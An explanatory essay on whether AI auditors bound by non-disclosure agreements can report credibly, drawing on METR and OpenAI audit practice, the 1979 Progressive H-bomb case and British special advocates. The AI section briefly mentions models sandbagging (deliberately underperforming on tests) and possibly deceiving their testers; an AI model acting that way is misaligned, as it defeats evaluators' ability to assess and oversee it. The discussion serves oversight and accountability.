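# Can AI auditors bound by non-disclosure agreements report their findings credibly?

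## How a confidential AI review works and what its readers take on trust

In an AI audit, outsiders examine an AI company's systems or its claims about them. Some audits need no confidential material, since anyone can pay for access to a chatbot and test it. Others depend on material the company keeps private, such as an unreleased model or the results of its own tests. Companies usually show this material only to auditors who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a party to reveal specified information. An auditor who signs becomes a gagged reviewer, someone who may see confidential material on condition of not passing on some or all of it. The auditor then publishes conclusions, and the public has to decide how far to believe them without seeing all the evidence.

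Courts met this problem long before AI companies did. In the *Progressive* case of 1979, lawyers with security clearances heard classified evidence that they could not discuss with their own clients. In AI the practice is young but established. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company behind ChatGPT has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. In October and November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published reviews of two sections of a risk report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. (A risk report is a developer's own written argument about how dangerous its AI systems are, with the evidence for it.)

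### From the contract to the published text

A review begins with an agreement between the company and the assessor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that companies grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and that companies can strongly influence the review's timing, scope and publication. Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the subject but also have a stake in it. Their description of the contracts is supported by excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with assessors, which the company published in November 2025 to illustrate the usual terms.

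Under those terms, an assessor may publish research from the work if the use is non-commercial, the text reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance permission, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work product, the terms of the contract, and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned date of publication. Because the definition extends to "versions and snapshots" of a model, an auditor who tests an early version may still hold confidential results after the finished one is released. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and an assessor may disclose what a law or a court requires. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. The company says no payment depends on the result.

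The auditor then gets access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access by depth. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, which lets the auditor inspect the calculations inside the model and train it further. Even white-box access doesn't require giving the auditor a copy of the weights, which are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, but an interface can let auditors run some of these analyses while the weights stay on the company's machines.

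Some auditors also receive a version of the model without safeguards, so they can test whether the model is able to do what it would normally refuse to do. For a similar reason, OpenAI gave several organisations the raw reasoning text that its models write before answering. That text can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Training details and the company's internal test results help auditors put their own results in context and look where the company's staff did not. Auditors often have little time for this work. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note, while longer reviews run past 20 working days.

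Could an auditor skip the contract and test the public product? Up to a point. But safeguards on the public version can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on use may leave the auditor with too few trials for a statistically sound result. The test also comes too late to affect the release. Brundage and colleagues expect the gap to widen, for four reasons:

- Companies may use some dangerous systems only in-house, or sell versions with fewer guardrails to chosen customers.
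- As criminals and states misuse AI, companies will publish less about its risks. They already hold back details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.
- Systems in which several models work together give away less, in their final output, about how they produced it.
- More capable models may deceive their testers or underperform on purpose.

The last two are predictions. The first is close to a proof on its own, because people can't use tests of a public product to learn about a model that is not on sale.

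After receiving the material, the auditor questions the company. For its review of Anthropic's summer 2025 risk report, METR (2025) obtained extra written and spoken evidence. For a later review of an Anthropic report, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions. Spoken answers are harder for readers to check because there may be no document to release later.

The company's report and the auditor's assessment may then both change during drafting. In the 2025 review, Anthropic's report and METR's assessment of it each went through several revisions. Revision is healthy because it lets a company fix bad arguments, but readers of the final texts cannot tell which objections the auditor raised along the way unless someone lists them. After outsiders examined its risk tests for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI listed the recommendations it had adopted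 and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

Under a contractual right called publication review, the company reads the auditor's report before it is published. OpenAI describes the purpose as protecting confidential information and ensuring factual accuracy, but the approval clause in its excerpts is broader and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. The public may get a shortened version of what the auditor wrote. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the full text go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. In the public version, an auditor can at least mark which conclusions rest on evidence the reader cannot see, as METR tries to do.

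### The case for secrecy and the case against

Some findings would help an attacker. If an auditor finds a prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, publishing it would be reckless, even if the public might learn from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, singles out documents about safeguards because their details could show people how to bypass those safeguards. It asks that auditors receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that companies protect their training data and model weights.

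Each auditor is also another place from which secrets can leak or be stolen. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely, but they note that the probabilities available with grey-box access can let someone work out a model's size and design, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards for a cyberattack. People who review several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Auditors can be targets for thieves too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and, in a later incident, probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

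Precautions can reduce this risk. METR (2026) reports that it uses six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and shows the model's answers only to the researchers on that evaluation. Charnock and colleagues add measures from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically.

NDAs also protect commercial secrets. A training method may have cost a company a lot of money to develop, and a rival could copy it from a good enough description. Companies often have no legal duty to submit to these reviews, so one that expected an auditor's report to reveal its methods could decline. The most practical argument for NDAs is probably that auditors might have much less to report without them.

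However, the company under review has a conflict of interest, because it has a large say in what counts as secret. The definitions are broad, as OpenAI's excerpts show, and a company's concern for security can be mixed with concern for its reputation. Charnock and colleagues list, among the security risks of deeper access, the reputational damage a company would suffer if worrying behaviour by its model became public. That damage would be real, but the public would want to know about the behaviour, and an NDA broad enough to protect the model's weights may well cover it too.

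Secrecy also stops other experts from repeating the work, so an honest mistake by the auditor can go unnoticed as easily as a misleading statement by the company.

Much of the disagreement shrinks once a review's details are separated from its conclusions. Misuse, theft and trade secrets are reasons to withhold a prompt, a diagram or a training recipe, but seldom a conclusion such as "we think these safeguards are inadequate". It is harder to answer the argument that a company might refuse any review whose conclusions it could not control. The public could then lose safety improvements, since a private review can still make a product safer. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by British and American government institutes that found problems which developers fixed before release. But the public would lose very little evidence, because a review that could only have come out favourable gives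 outsiders little reason to trust the product.

### Redaction, editorial control and veto

A right to read a report in advance may come with any of three powers over it. Suppose an auditor's draft reads: "Our tester got past the model's safeguards in 14 of 40 attempts. We consider the safeguards inadequate." The draft then gives the exact wording that worked.

Redaction is the removal of specific passages from a published text. Here the company removes the wording that worked. Unless it marks the redaction with a black bar or a note, the text doesn't show that anything is missing.

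Editorial control is a company's power to change an auditor's conclusions, wording or tone. For example, the company could change "inadequate" to "still maturing" without altering any of the numbers.

A veto is a company's right to block publication of an entire report. If the company withholds its approval, no one outside learns of the 14 attempts.

A clause that requires written approval can provide all three, since a company that can refuse a text can also say which changes would win its consent. Checks for accuracy come close to editing. If two of the 14 successes were counting errors, the company should point this out, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies a structured chance to correct factual mistakes without undue influence over the conclusions. But "inadequate" is a judgement, so a company that objects to the word as inaccurate is editing the report rather than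 correcting it.

### What the reader takes on trust

Someone who reads a gagged reviewer's report and believes it is accepting four things:

1. The auditor saw enough.
2. The company told the auditor the truth.
3. Nobody softened the text.
4. Bad findings would also have appeared.

An auditor with black-box access and a few days may honestly report finding nothing dangerous when the model has a dangerous ability that the test missed. Charnock and colleagues call this a false negative. The principle of minimum necessary information makes such errors more likely if the company decides what is necessary. A report can help readers by stating what access the auditors had and for how long, so that specialists can judge whether it was enough.

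Checking the company's honesty is harder. An auditor who works from documents and interviews depends on the people who wrote the documents and gave the answers. The auditor can be misled even if no one lies, because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, documentation describes a system's intended design, which may differ from how the system runs. Deliberate deception is even harder to rule out. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much assurance they give, and only their highest level can rule out deception. They considered that level infeasible as of January 2026.

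An auditor can soften its findings without the company asking. If it hopes for access to the next model, it has a reason to choose milder wording, even when it is promised payment regardless of the results. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Readers see only the finished report, so they cannot compare its wording with earlier drafts.

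Even a close reading of a published report cannot show whether bad findings would have been published too. The auditor's silence also reveals little. METR limits knowledge of which developer it is working with to the researchers involved. Its policy warns staff against confirming even that they lack access to something, because if they denied having access in one case, declining to comment in the next would suggest that they had it. This is a sensible way to protect a client's secrets, but it means that if a company vetoed a damning report, an outsider might see exactly what they would have seen if no review had taken place.

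## The Progressive case: lawyers who could not tell their clients what they heard

In March 1979 the United States government asked a federal court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Much of the government's evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers could see it if they obtained security clearances and said nothing about it afterwards, even to their clients. This is split access, in which a representative sees evidence that the people represented may not see or hear about. Six months later the government dropped the case, and many of the sealed papers eventually became public. We can therefore compare what the court believed in March 1979 with what anyone could have found in a library at the time.

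### An article that was secret from birth

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to look into government secrecy about nuclear weapons. Morland had taken only a few science courses at university. He spent about six months reading, interviewing officials and scientists, and touring weapons plants on visits the Department of Energy had arranged. He wanted to show that an outsider could work out what many people considered the ultimate secret. If he could, he reasoned, so could a foreign government, and the secrecy mainly kept Americans out of the debate about their own weapons. His argument worked only if his description of the bomb was right.

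The most detailed account is *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), by four physicists who helped the defence. They write that a draft reached the Department of Energy through a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who thought the magazine shouldn't print it. With a deadline close, the editors then sent the department the final version and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that parts of the article were classified and asked the magazine not to publish it. A day later an official said the magazine need only remove the secret passages, about a fifth of the text, and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

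The government could classify an article it had not written because of how the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data". The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except data the government has declassified, regardless of who produced the data or where they got it. On the government's reading, such information is therefore classified from the moment it exists, a doctrine that lawyers call "born secret" or "classified at birth". A writer who combined facts from encyclopedias could end up with a document he had no right to publish. The Act also forbids people to pass on Restricted Data if they have reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the government can ask a court to stop them in advance.

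### How the court divided the evidence

On 9 March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order against publication. He said from the bench that he would want to think for a long time before he "gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda. Five days later he issued a protective order to keep sensitive filings out of public view.

From then on, the public could attend open hearings and read filings from which the government had deleted passages. The full filings were sealed, and the court discussed them in closed sessions. The defence's own papers went through the same process. In one sworn statement, Morland described asking about 30 students at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew how the bomb worked. The government deleted the answer one student had given in front of the whole room.

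Anyone who wanted to see the sealed file or attend a closed session needed a clearance, which came with a non-disclosure agreement. Morland and the editors refused to sign because they had produced the article without classified documents, and the agreement would have barred them from publishing it. They were therefore excluded from the closed sessions, but they had not agreed to keep anything secret.

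The defendants' lawyers accepted security clearances. Knoll (1979), in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, reports that the lawyers could examine the secret filings only under conditions "that ranged from inconvenient to impossible". The court forbade the lawyers to give their clients any Restricted Data or tell them what had happened in the closed sessions. Knoll was a defendant and wrote somewhat angrily, but the government did openly oppose letting the defendants read its sealed filings.

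The government had a respectable reason for withholding its papers from people who refused to promise to keep them secret. The papers officially confirmed certain facts about the bomb and corrected mistakes in Morland's article, so the two together would have been a better guide to the weapon than the article alone.

### What the lawyers could not ask Morland

The most damaging secret evidence came from two government physicists, Jack Rosengren and William Grayson. In sealed affidavits (sworn written statements), they alleged that Morland must have had "a great deal of guidance" from someone with access to secret designs. They pointed to the many details for which he cited no public source.

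An ordinary defence lawyer would have answered this by asking the client where he got each detail. Here the lawyers could read the accusation but couldn't take it to Morland, the only person who knew the answers. He had learned only the outline of the accusation, so he replied in general terms. He swore that he had never tried to list every person he had talked to or every document he had read, and that he had worked by elimination, asking knowledgeable people whether his diagrams were accurate. This may well have been true, but it didn't explain where he got the particular details. Morland had been given much less than a gist, which is a summary of secret evidence full enough for the excluded person to answer it.

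The sealed affidavits also discussed the errors that Rosengren and Grayson had found in Morland's article and in the defence's statements, and included an argument that it was hard to infer a design from open sources. Morland could have helped his lawyers respond to both points. An error might have counted in his favour, because someone copying from a secret document would have been less likely to make it. Thomas Pickering of the State Department submitted another sealed affidavit, with intelligence about which countries might try to build nuclear weapons. Morland could not have added much to that, but an independent expert on the spread of nuclear weapons might have.

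The arrangement certainly damaged the defence, but Warren might have ruled the same way without it. DeVolpi and colleagues later examined the government's analysis and found nothing to justify the charge of inside help, and the government never prosecuted anyone. They believe the charge had a strong psychological effect on the court and that the government's case would have been substantially weaker without it. But Warren's published opinion doesn't repeat the charge. If anything, it suggests that Morland didn't need inside help, because it credits him with the skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions.

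### What the scientists could do instead

Scientific witnesses filled part of the gap. Theodore Postol, a physicist with no experience of weapons research, swore that any competent physicist could start from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, and reach Morland's conclusions "not within years, but within hours". Postol set out the reasoning in a second affidavit, which the government sealed. The government later released a version without his conclusions or the page numbers of his references. But his first affidavit, which was public, had the same references attached with page numbers, so anyone who compared the two could see which pages the government was worried about.

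Ray Kidder was in a stronger position because he already knew the secrets. He was a senior weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the country's two centres of nuclear weapons design. He swore that Rosengren's statements were "misleading and, in part, factually in error". Morland, in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*, calls him the star witness for the defence. But the government put much of Kidder's affidavit in the secret file too, so the public could read that he thought Rosengren was wrong, but not his full reasons.

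Five other physicists gave evidence though they were not legally free to read the article. Two had refused clearance on principle, and the Justice Department had not cleared the other three before the hearing on 26 March, according to editor's notes in *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979), the magazine's selection of affidavits from both sides. The five could swear to what physicists in general knew but couldn't compare it with what Morland had written. The government then objected that the defence's witnesses were not weapons designers with a working knowledge of the secret data, which was true of most of them, but the government also decided who could acquire that knowledge.

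Some of the harm came instead from Warren's decision to rule on written statements and oral argument, which meant that nobody cross-examined Rosengren. A cleared lawyer could have questioned him in a closed session, perhaps with Kidder's advice, and still told Morland nothing. Split access would have been less damaging if the people with access had been able to test what they saw in this way. The magazine's lawyers argued on appeal that the lack of live testimony had obstructed the defence and led the court into error.

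### One panel refused, another offered

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for free speech and other rights, proposed another way to test the evidence: the court could appoint independent experts to judge how sensitive the article was. Three of the physicists who wrote *Born Secret* filed an affidavit in support. The government objected that such a panel had no proper place in the court's review, and that the main dispute was "not factual but judgmental".

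Judge Warren rejected the ACLU's proposal for a panel, writing in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) that it "would merely proliferate the opinions of experts arrayed on both sides of the issue". That is a fair worry about harm, because nobody could measure how much sooner some country might get the bomb. But what was already public was mostly a factual question, and a panel could have settled a good part of it by searching libraries.

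Warren then proposed a different panel, which would mediate between the two sides. Each side would name two senior weapons scientists and two representatives of the media. From these nominees, Warren would choose two scientists and two media representatives, and he would add a respected lawyer or retired judge as chair. After receiving clearances, the five would have ten days to seek agreement on which passages to delete. The idea of settling out of court came from the Federation of American Scientists, which had urged the magazine to consider the damage the article could do. Warren gave both sides until two o'clock that afternoon to answer and said he would issue the injunction if either refused.

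The magazine's lawyers and editors unanimously rejected the offer. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (The Press, 1979) reported that the magazine's principal lawyer, Earl Munson, told the court that the editors considered their right to press freedom non-negotiable. Warren had assumed in his opinion that the government would have an interest in settling, since it wanted only some technical material removed. Under his terms, the magazine's refusal was enough to bring the injunction.

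The editors refused mediation, from which they had little to gain. Warren would issue the same injunction ten days later if it failed, and the magazine would print a text that the government had agreed to if it succeeded. The mediators had no power to declare the information public and let the magazine print all of it. But by refusing, the editors gave up a possible benefit, since a cleared panel might have found the objections weak, and its report to the judge would have carried more weight than a defendant's word.

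### Warren's reasons and his critics

An order that forbids publication in advance is a "prior restraint". American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and Warren accepted that this presumption was heavy. To his knowledge, nobody had ever imposed such a restraint on an American publication. He justified it by citing *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 opinion in which the Supreme Court said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the location of its troops. He wrote that technical information about the hydrogen bomb was the modern equivalent of troop locations.

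Warren also had to address the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He distinguished it because those papers were historical, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute covered them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covered Morland's article.

Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid blind alleys and build the bomb sooner. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, he reasoned, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details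 to debate nuclear policy.

This is a serious argument, and many people who had no wish to help the government agreed with at least part of it. The *Washington Post* urged the magazine to delete the passages voluntarily. Kosta Tsipis, a physicist whose affidavit accompanied the outside briefs, thought the article fell far short of what a country would need to build a working weapon but could shorten the time it took. Before the government acted, George Stanford, a physicist who co-wrote *Born Secret*, had told the editors that publication might prompt research that would not otherwise have begun.

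The disparity of risk favors the government almost regardless of the evidence. Even a slight chance of the end of the world outweighs any magazine article, so the government hardly needs to prove anything. The Supreme Court's test was meant to prevent this. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart had asked whether publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The *New York Times* and other newspapers complained in a brief to the appeals court that Warren had misquoted the test and asked only for a "likelihood" of such damage. His findings do use that word. He also wrote in them that publication "will" cause immediate damage, but only that the article "could" shorten the work of certain countries.

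Critics also thought that Warren had deferred too much. The *New York Times* wrote in an editorial that he had yielded to distinguished government witnesses whose judgments he felt too ignorant to dispute. His wording gives this some support. Rosengren had sworn that nowhere was there "a correct description of the type of design" that American weapons used, and Warren's finding on the same point is nearly identical, with "in the public domain" added. Warren also cited an "impressive" affidavit from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics who had worked on the first atomic bombs. Bethe's support was significant because he knew the subject himself, but some of the other government witnesses lacked that knowledge. One admitted that he was not technically competent to assess the article and had relied on his colleagues' affidavits, so the number of affidavits exaggerated the amount of independent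 evidence.

The defence also argued that the First Amendment did not allow a judge to decide what a magazine "needs" to print to make its point. Morland's point was that the supposed secret was not secret, and he could hardly show this without printing it. Warren would presumably have answered that the magazine could argue against secrecy in general terms. But readers would then have had to take Morland's word that the information was not secret, much as readers of a report by an AI auditor bound by a non-disclosure agreement may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

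### What was already on the shelf

Warren's finding that the information was not public was already wrong when he made it. Dimitri Rotow, an ACLU researcher, found a 1956 weapons report on the open shelves of the public library in Los Alamos, New Mexico. The government had declassified it by mistake. A second report, from 1958, had also been public, and the government conceded that this one revealed all three concepts it was trying to protect.

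Both reports came from Livermore, whose director, Roger Batzel, had sworn that he personally reviewed all the public literature on thermonuclear weapons. He was certain he would have known if anyone had published the data before. There's no reason to think he was lying, but people who work with classified information don't need the open literature and may not know it well, as one of the defence's witnesses had pointed out. So although they could best say whether Morland's description was accurate, they were not the best judges of whether it was secret.

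The defence asked Warren to lift the injunction. On 15 June he refused in a one-page order and put his reasons in a sealed appendix. The defendants asked to read the appendix and were refused, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Knoll still had not read the reasons for the ruling against him and Morland when he wrote his account for the November issue.

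The government has since declassified the appendix. Warren's main reason was that a mistaken declassification did not legally put the reports in the public domain. But he also wrote that in March he had found public information on possibly two of the three concepts. The injunction had rested on keeping the third one secret. His public findings had conceded only that "some information" had appeared in scattered sources, so readers could not have known that most of the government's list might already have been public. This omission was material because the information would have changed a reader's confidence in the conclusion. It would also have shown the defence where to concentrate.

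According to Knoll, the government later admitted that two of the concepts were public and said that Morland had got the third wrong. If so, the injunction protected an idea that the article did not correctly describe. But Warren had found in May that the article described the weapon correctly.

The lawsuit itself gave information away. Nobody outside the weapons programme could tell whether Morland was right until senior officials swore in public affidavits that his account was essentially correct. The government admitted in a sealed memorandum that bringing the case had confirmed this. When the physicists who wrote *Born Secret* complained about this breach of secrecy in a letter to Senator John Glenn, the Department of Energy classified the letter. A student newspaper at Berkeley, the *Daily Californian*, published it anyway.

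Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, brought the case to an end. He had pieced together his own description of the bomb without seeing Morland's, and he put it in a letter to another senator. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian* from printing the letter, but a newspaper in Madison printed it the next day. On 17 September, days after three appeals judges had heard the magazine's case, the government announced that it would drop the suit. The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

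The government withdrew before the appeals judges could rule, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional, and the rule stayed in the Act. The government also tried to keep some of the legal papers secret permanently, and the two sides did not settle what would happen to the sealed material until 1980.

Some of the information in the dispute may still have been worth protecting. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that Morland's general ideas were public or easy to deduce, and that his article contained errors and none of the measurements a weapons programme would need. They regard the 1956 report as far more sensitive, since it held experimental results that a country could otherwise get only by testing bombs. By their account, the government fought for six months over Morland's article after leaving the more dangerous report on a library shelf. Opinions about openness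 have also shifted. The Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*, remarks given at a conference on the case's anniversary, cites Libya's purchase of a workable bomb design and argues that the problem now is to keep such information from getting out.

Kidder and Bethe came closest to settling how secret Morland's material had been. They had supported opposite sides, but both knew the classified facts, so in 1979 they could argue by letter without holding anything back from each other. Kidder wrote that a foreign team would certainly find the relevant public articles and would certainly deduce the secret once it put them side by side. Bethe replied that Kidder had correctly identified the source of their disagreement, which was whether to consider the articles separately or together. The judge had needed this kind of exchange but never held a hearing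 that could have produced it. The public had to wait more than two decades to read the letters, as Secrecy News (2002) noted when it announced their release.

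## Special advocates in Britain: how much the excluded person must be told

In the *Progressive* case, split access lasted for only one lawsuit. Britain made it permanent in 1997, when Parliament created a commission to hear appeals by foreigners whom the government wanted to deport on national security grounds. The government could show the commission secret evidence that the appellant never saw. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, argued the appellant's side in the closed hearing. Parliament later extended this arrangement, called a closed material procedure, to other measures against terrorism suspects. The Justice and Security Act 2013 allowed it in civil claims in the higher courts.

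The government's law officers appoint a special advocate, who acts in the excluded person's interests but, unlike an ordinary lawyer, does not take instructions from them. In the High Court judgment *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, Chamberlain (2026) recalls that some early detainees refused to take part because the same law officers also advised the ministers who were detaining them. After a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, the government agreed to let excluded people choose from a list of cleared lawyers, and nearly all now do.

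The case for the system is that the alternatives may be worse. Before 2013 the government could keep secret evidence out of an ordinary civil claim, but then neither side could use it. Ministers complained that they had to settle claims they might have won. Claimants could also lose if the proof they needed was secret. Campaigners who challenged arms sales to Saudi Arabia won on appeal only because the judges could read closed evidence, according to Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge who reviewed the 2013 Act in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022).

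### A closed case, step by step

The government usually starts by asking the judge to declare that the case may include closed evidence. To do so, the judge must find that someone would otherwise have to disclose material damaging to national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.

At first the advocate can talk freely with the excluded person, who has to guess what might be relevant. Ouseley says this ends once the secret material arrives. From then on the advocate needs permission to send the person any message about the case, and the government sees the draft and may object. The person can still write to the advocate, but the advocate may only acknowledge receipt. Where there are two advocates, the government sometimes gives the material to only one of them at first, so that the other can keep talking to the excluded person.

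The advocate then argues for more disclosure. The government gives the judge and the advocate all the relevant material, and the advocate lists the passages that the excluded person ought to see. The advocate can argue that disclosing a passage would do no harm, or that a redacted version or a summary would convey its point safely. The government responds to each item. The two sides agree on much of the list, and the judge rules on the rest in a closed hearing. The advocate may also get approval to send the person a question that points towards an issue without revealing the evidence behind it.

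Sometimes the excluded side argues that the secret is already public. Apple and several campaign groups argued this in September 2026 before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to neither confirm nor deny that it had served Apple with a "technical capability notice" under its surveillance powers. The three judges heard part of the case in public, part without the campaigners, and part without the campaigners or Apple (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). A lawyer working for the tribunal argued on behalf of whoever was excluded. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the tribunal publicly confirmed in November that the notice existed.

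But the rules favour secrecy. If disclosure would damage national security, the judge must let the government withhold the material, however much it would help the other side, unless the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights requires more disclosure. Even if the judge refuses permission to withhold a document, the government can keep it secret, though the judge may then forbid the government to rely on it or make it concede the point. Ouseley found no case in which the government had kept a document secret after such a refusal.

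At the trial, the advocate may call evidence and cross-examine witnesses in the closed sessions, which nobody did in the *Progressive* case. The judge then writes an open judgment and a closed one. The intelligence services check the open draft for secrets, and the advocate can argue that passages in the closed judgment should be moved to the open one.

### The gist rule

An advocate who has read the whole file may still need the client's help to answer the allegations in it. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, and eleven of them took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the court accepted that a special advocate could partly make up for the secrecy by testing the evidence, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

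The court applied this test to each man separately. It found the procedure fair for those who had heard about particular purchases, documents and meetings, with names and dates, but unfair for four others. Two of the four knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists and had seen evidence about the money, but not the evidence that connected it to terrorism. The other two had heard little more than the accusation that they belonged to extremist groups.

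A few months later, in *Secretary of State v AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to control orders. These orders restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet, and required no conviction. The suspect must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions on them, but the government need not reveal its sources or all the details. If the suspect is told only general assertions and the decisive evidence is kept secret, the hearing is unfair, however strong that evidence is.

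Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, thought the suspect should get a gist even when the secret evidence seems overwhelming. He reasoned that a court often can't be sure it is, because facts that look damning may have an innocent explanation, and the suspect may be the only person able to give it. He also thought the public should be able to see justice done rather than take it on trust.

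Suppose the government tells a man that he associated with extremists between 2021 and 2023 and gave them practical support. He can deny it, but he can't account for everyone he met in three years. His advocate has read the file and knows that the whole allegation is about a van, but isn't allowed to ask him about any van.

Now suppose the government says, "In March 2022 you hired a white van in Luton for a man called Yusuf, knowing he would use it to move explosives." The man can reply that he hired the van to help his cousin move house, and the cousin can testify. The hire company's records may show that he returned it after two hours, having driven nine miles. Or he may admit that he lent Yusuf the van but deny knowing what it was for. The advocate can use any of these answers in the closed hearing, and the man still doesn't know whether the government learned about the van from an informant,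 a bugged telephone or a foreign agency.

The gist in the second version identifies the informant if only one other person knew about the van. The government must then choose between exposing its source and dropping the allegation, and without the allegation it may lose the control order. Lord Hoffmann thought that the European court had got the law wrong and that its rule might destroy the control order system, but he accepted that Britain had to follow the rule.

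A gist is very useful to the man with the van because he knows things that nobody in the closed hearing knows. Most readers of an AI audit have no such knowledge of the model, so a summary of what the auditor withheld helps them less directly. An outside expert may still be able to see from it which question the auditor forgot to ask.

### Where the right to a gist stops

Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer who lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and a cousin in a terrorism investigation. He sued the Home Office for discrimination, and it relied partly on closed evidence in its defence. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011) the Supreme Court held, with one judge dissenting, that he had no automatic right to a gist of that evidence, because he was claiming compensation and the state was not detaining him or restricting his movements.

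Ouseley reports that in cases under the 2013 Act, judges have commonly held that the *AF (No 3)* standard does not apply when the excluded person brought the claim. Someone who sues the government for complicity in his torture may therefore have a weaker right to be told the government's case than a suspect under a control order.

Giving the most protection to the people with the most to lose is reasonable, but the stakes for the excluded person don't affect whether the evidence is true. An allegation that nobody could answer is as likely to be mistaken in a claim for compensation as in a case about someone's liberty, so an outsider who wants to know what happened should trust the result less in both.

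### What the advocates say

In 2021, 33 special advocates sent Ouseley a joint account of the system's faults. Even this document needed government clearance. Angus McCullough, a signatory, writes in *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) that they asked on 8 June for permission to publish it and got permission on 24 June, six days before the deadline for evidence.

The special advocates told Ouseley that their power to call evidence was largely illusory. They had used it in only one case under the Act, to call experts. They also said that government lawyers tended to start by withholding whole documents and left the advocates to argue for each disclosure. Ministers had promised a searchable database of closed judgments so that advocates could find precedents, but the advocates never got a working one. The Royal Courts of Justice had a paper library of these judgments in a secure area.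 Ouseley inspected it and learned that no advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

When special advocates asked to advise excluded claimants on settling, by telling them how strong their case was, the government often objected that this would reveal something about the secret evidence. The advocates complained that it objected more often to optimistic advice than to pessimistic. If they are right, claimants heard a biased sample of their own advocates' opinions, even if every message that reached them was honest. A claimant who knew about the bias could treat silence as a mildly good sign, but most claimants probably didn't know.

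Ouseley counted 54 applications to use the closed procedure between June 2013 and June 2018, of which 35 were in England and Wales, 19 in Northern Ireland and none in Scotland. Judges granted most of them and never revoked a declaration. He concluded that the Act was working broadly as Parliament intended and found no evidence that the government had used national security as a pretext to hide embarrassment or wrongdoing.

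That conclusion deserves some weight, because Ouseley had read closed judgments as well as open ones. But he could not reveal what the closed ones said, so the public cannot check his reading. His terms of reference also excluded whether the procedure should exist at all. And the government had not defended any damages claim to a full trial, though enabling it to do so was a main purpose of the Act. Claims tended to settle after the judge had decided what the government must disclose but before it had disclosed anything. Ouseley thought these settlements were probably better informed than they would have been without the Act. That is likely true of the government, which knew the secret evidence when it bargained, but the claimants' own lawyers did not.

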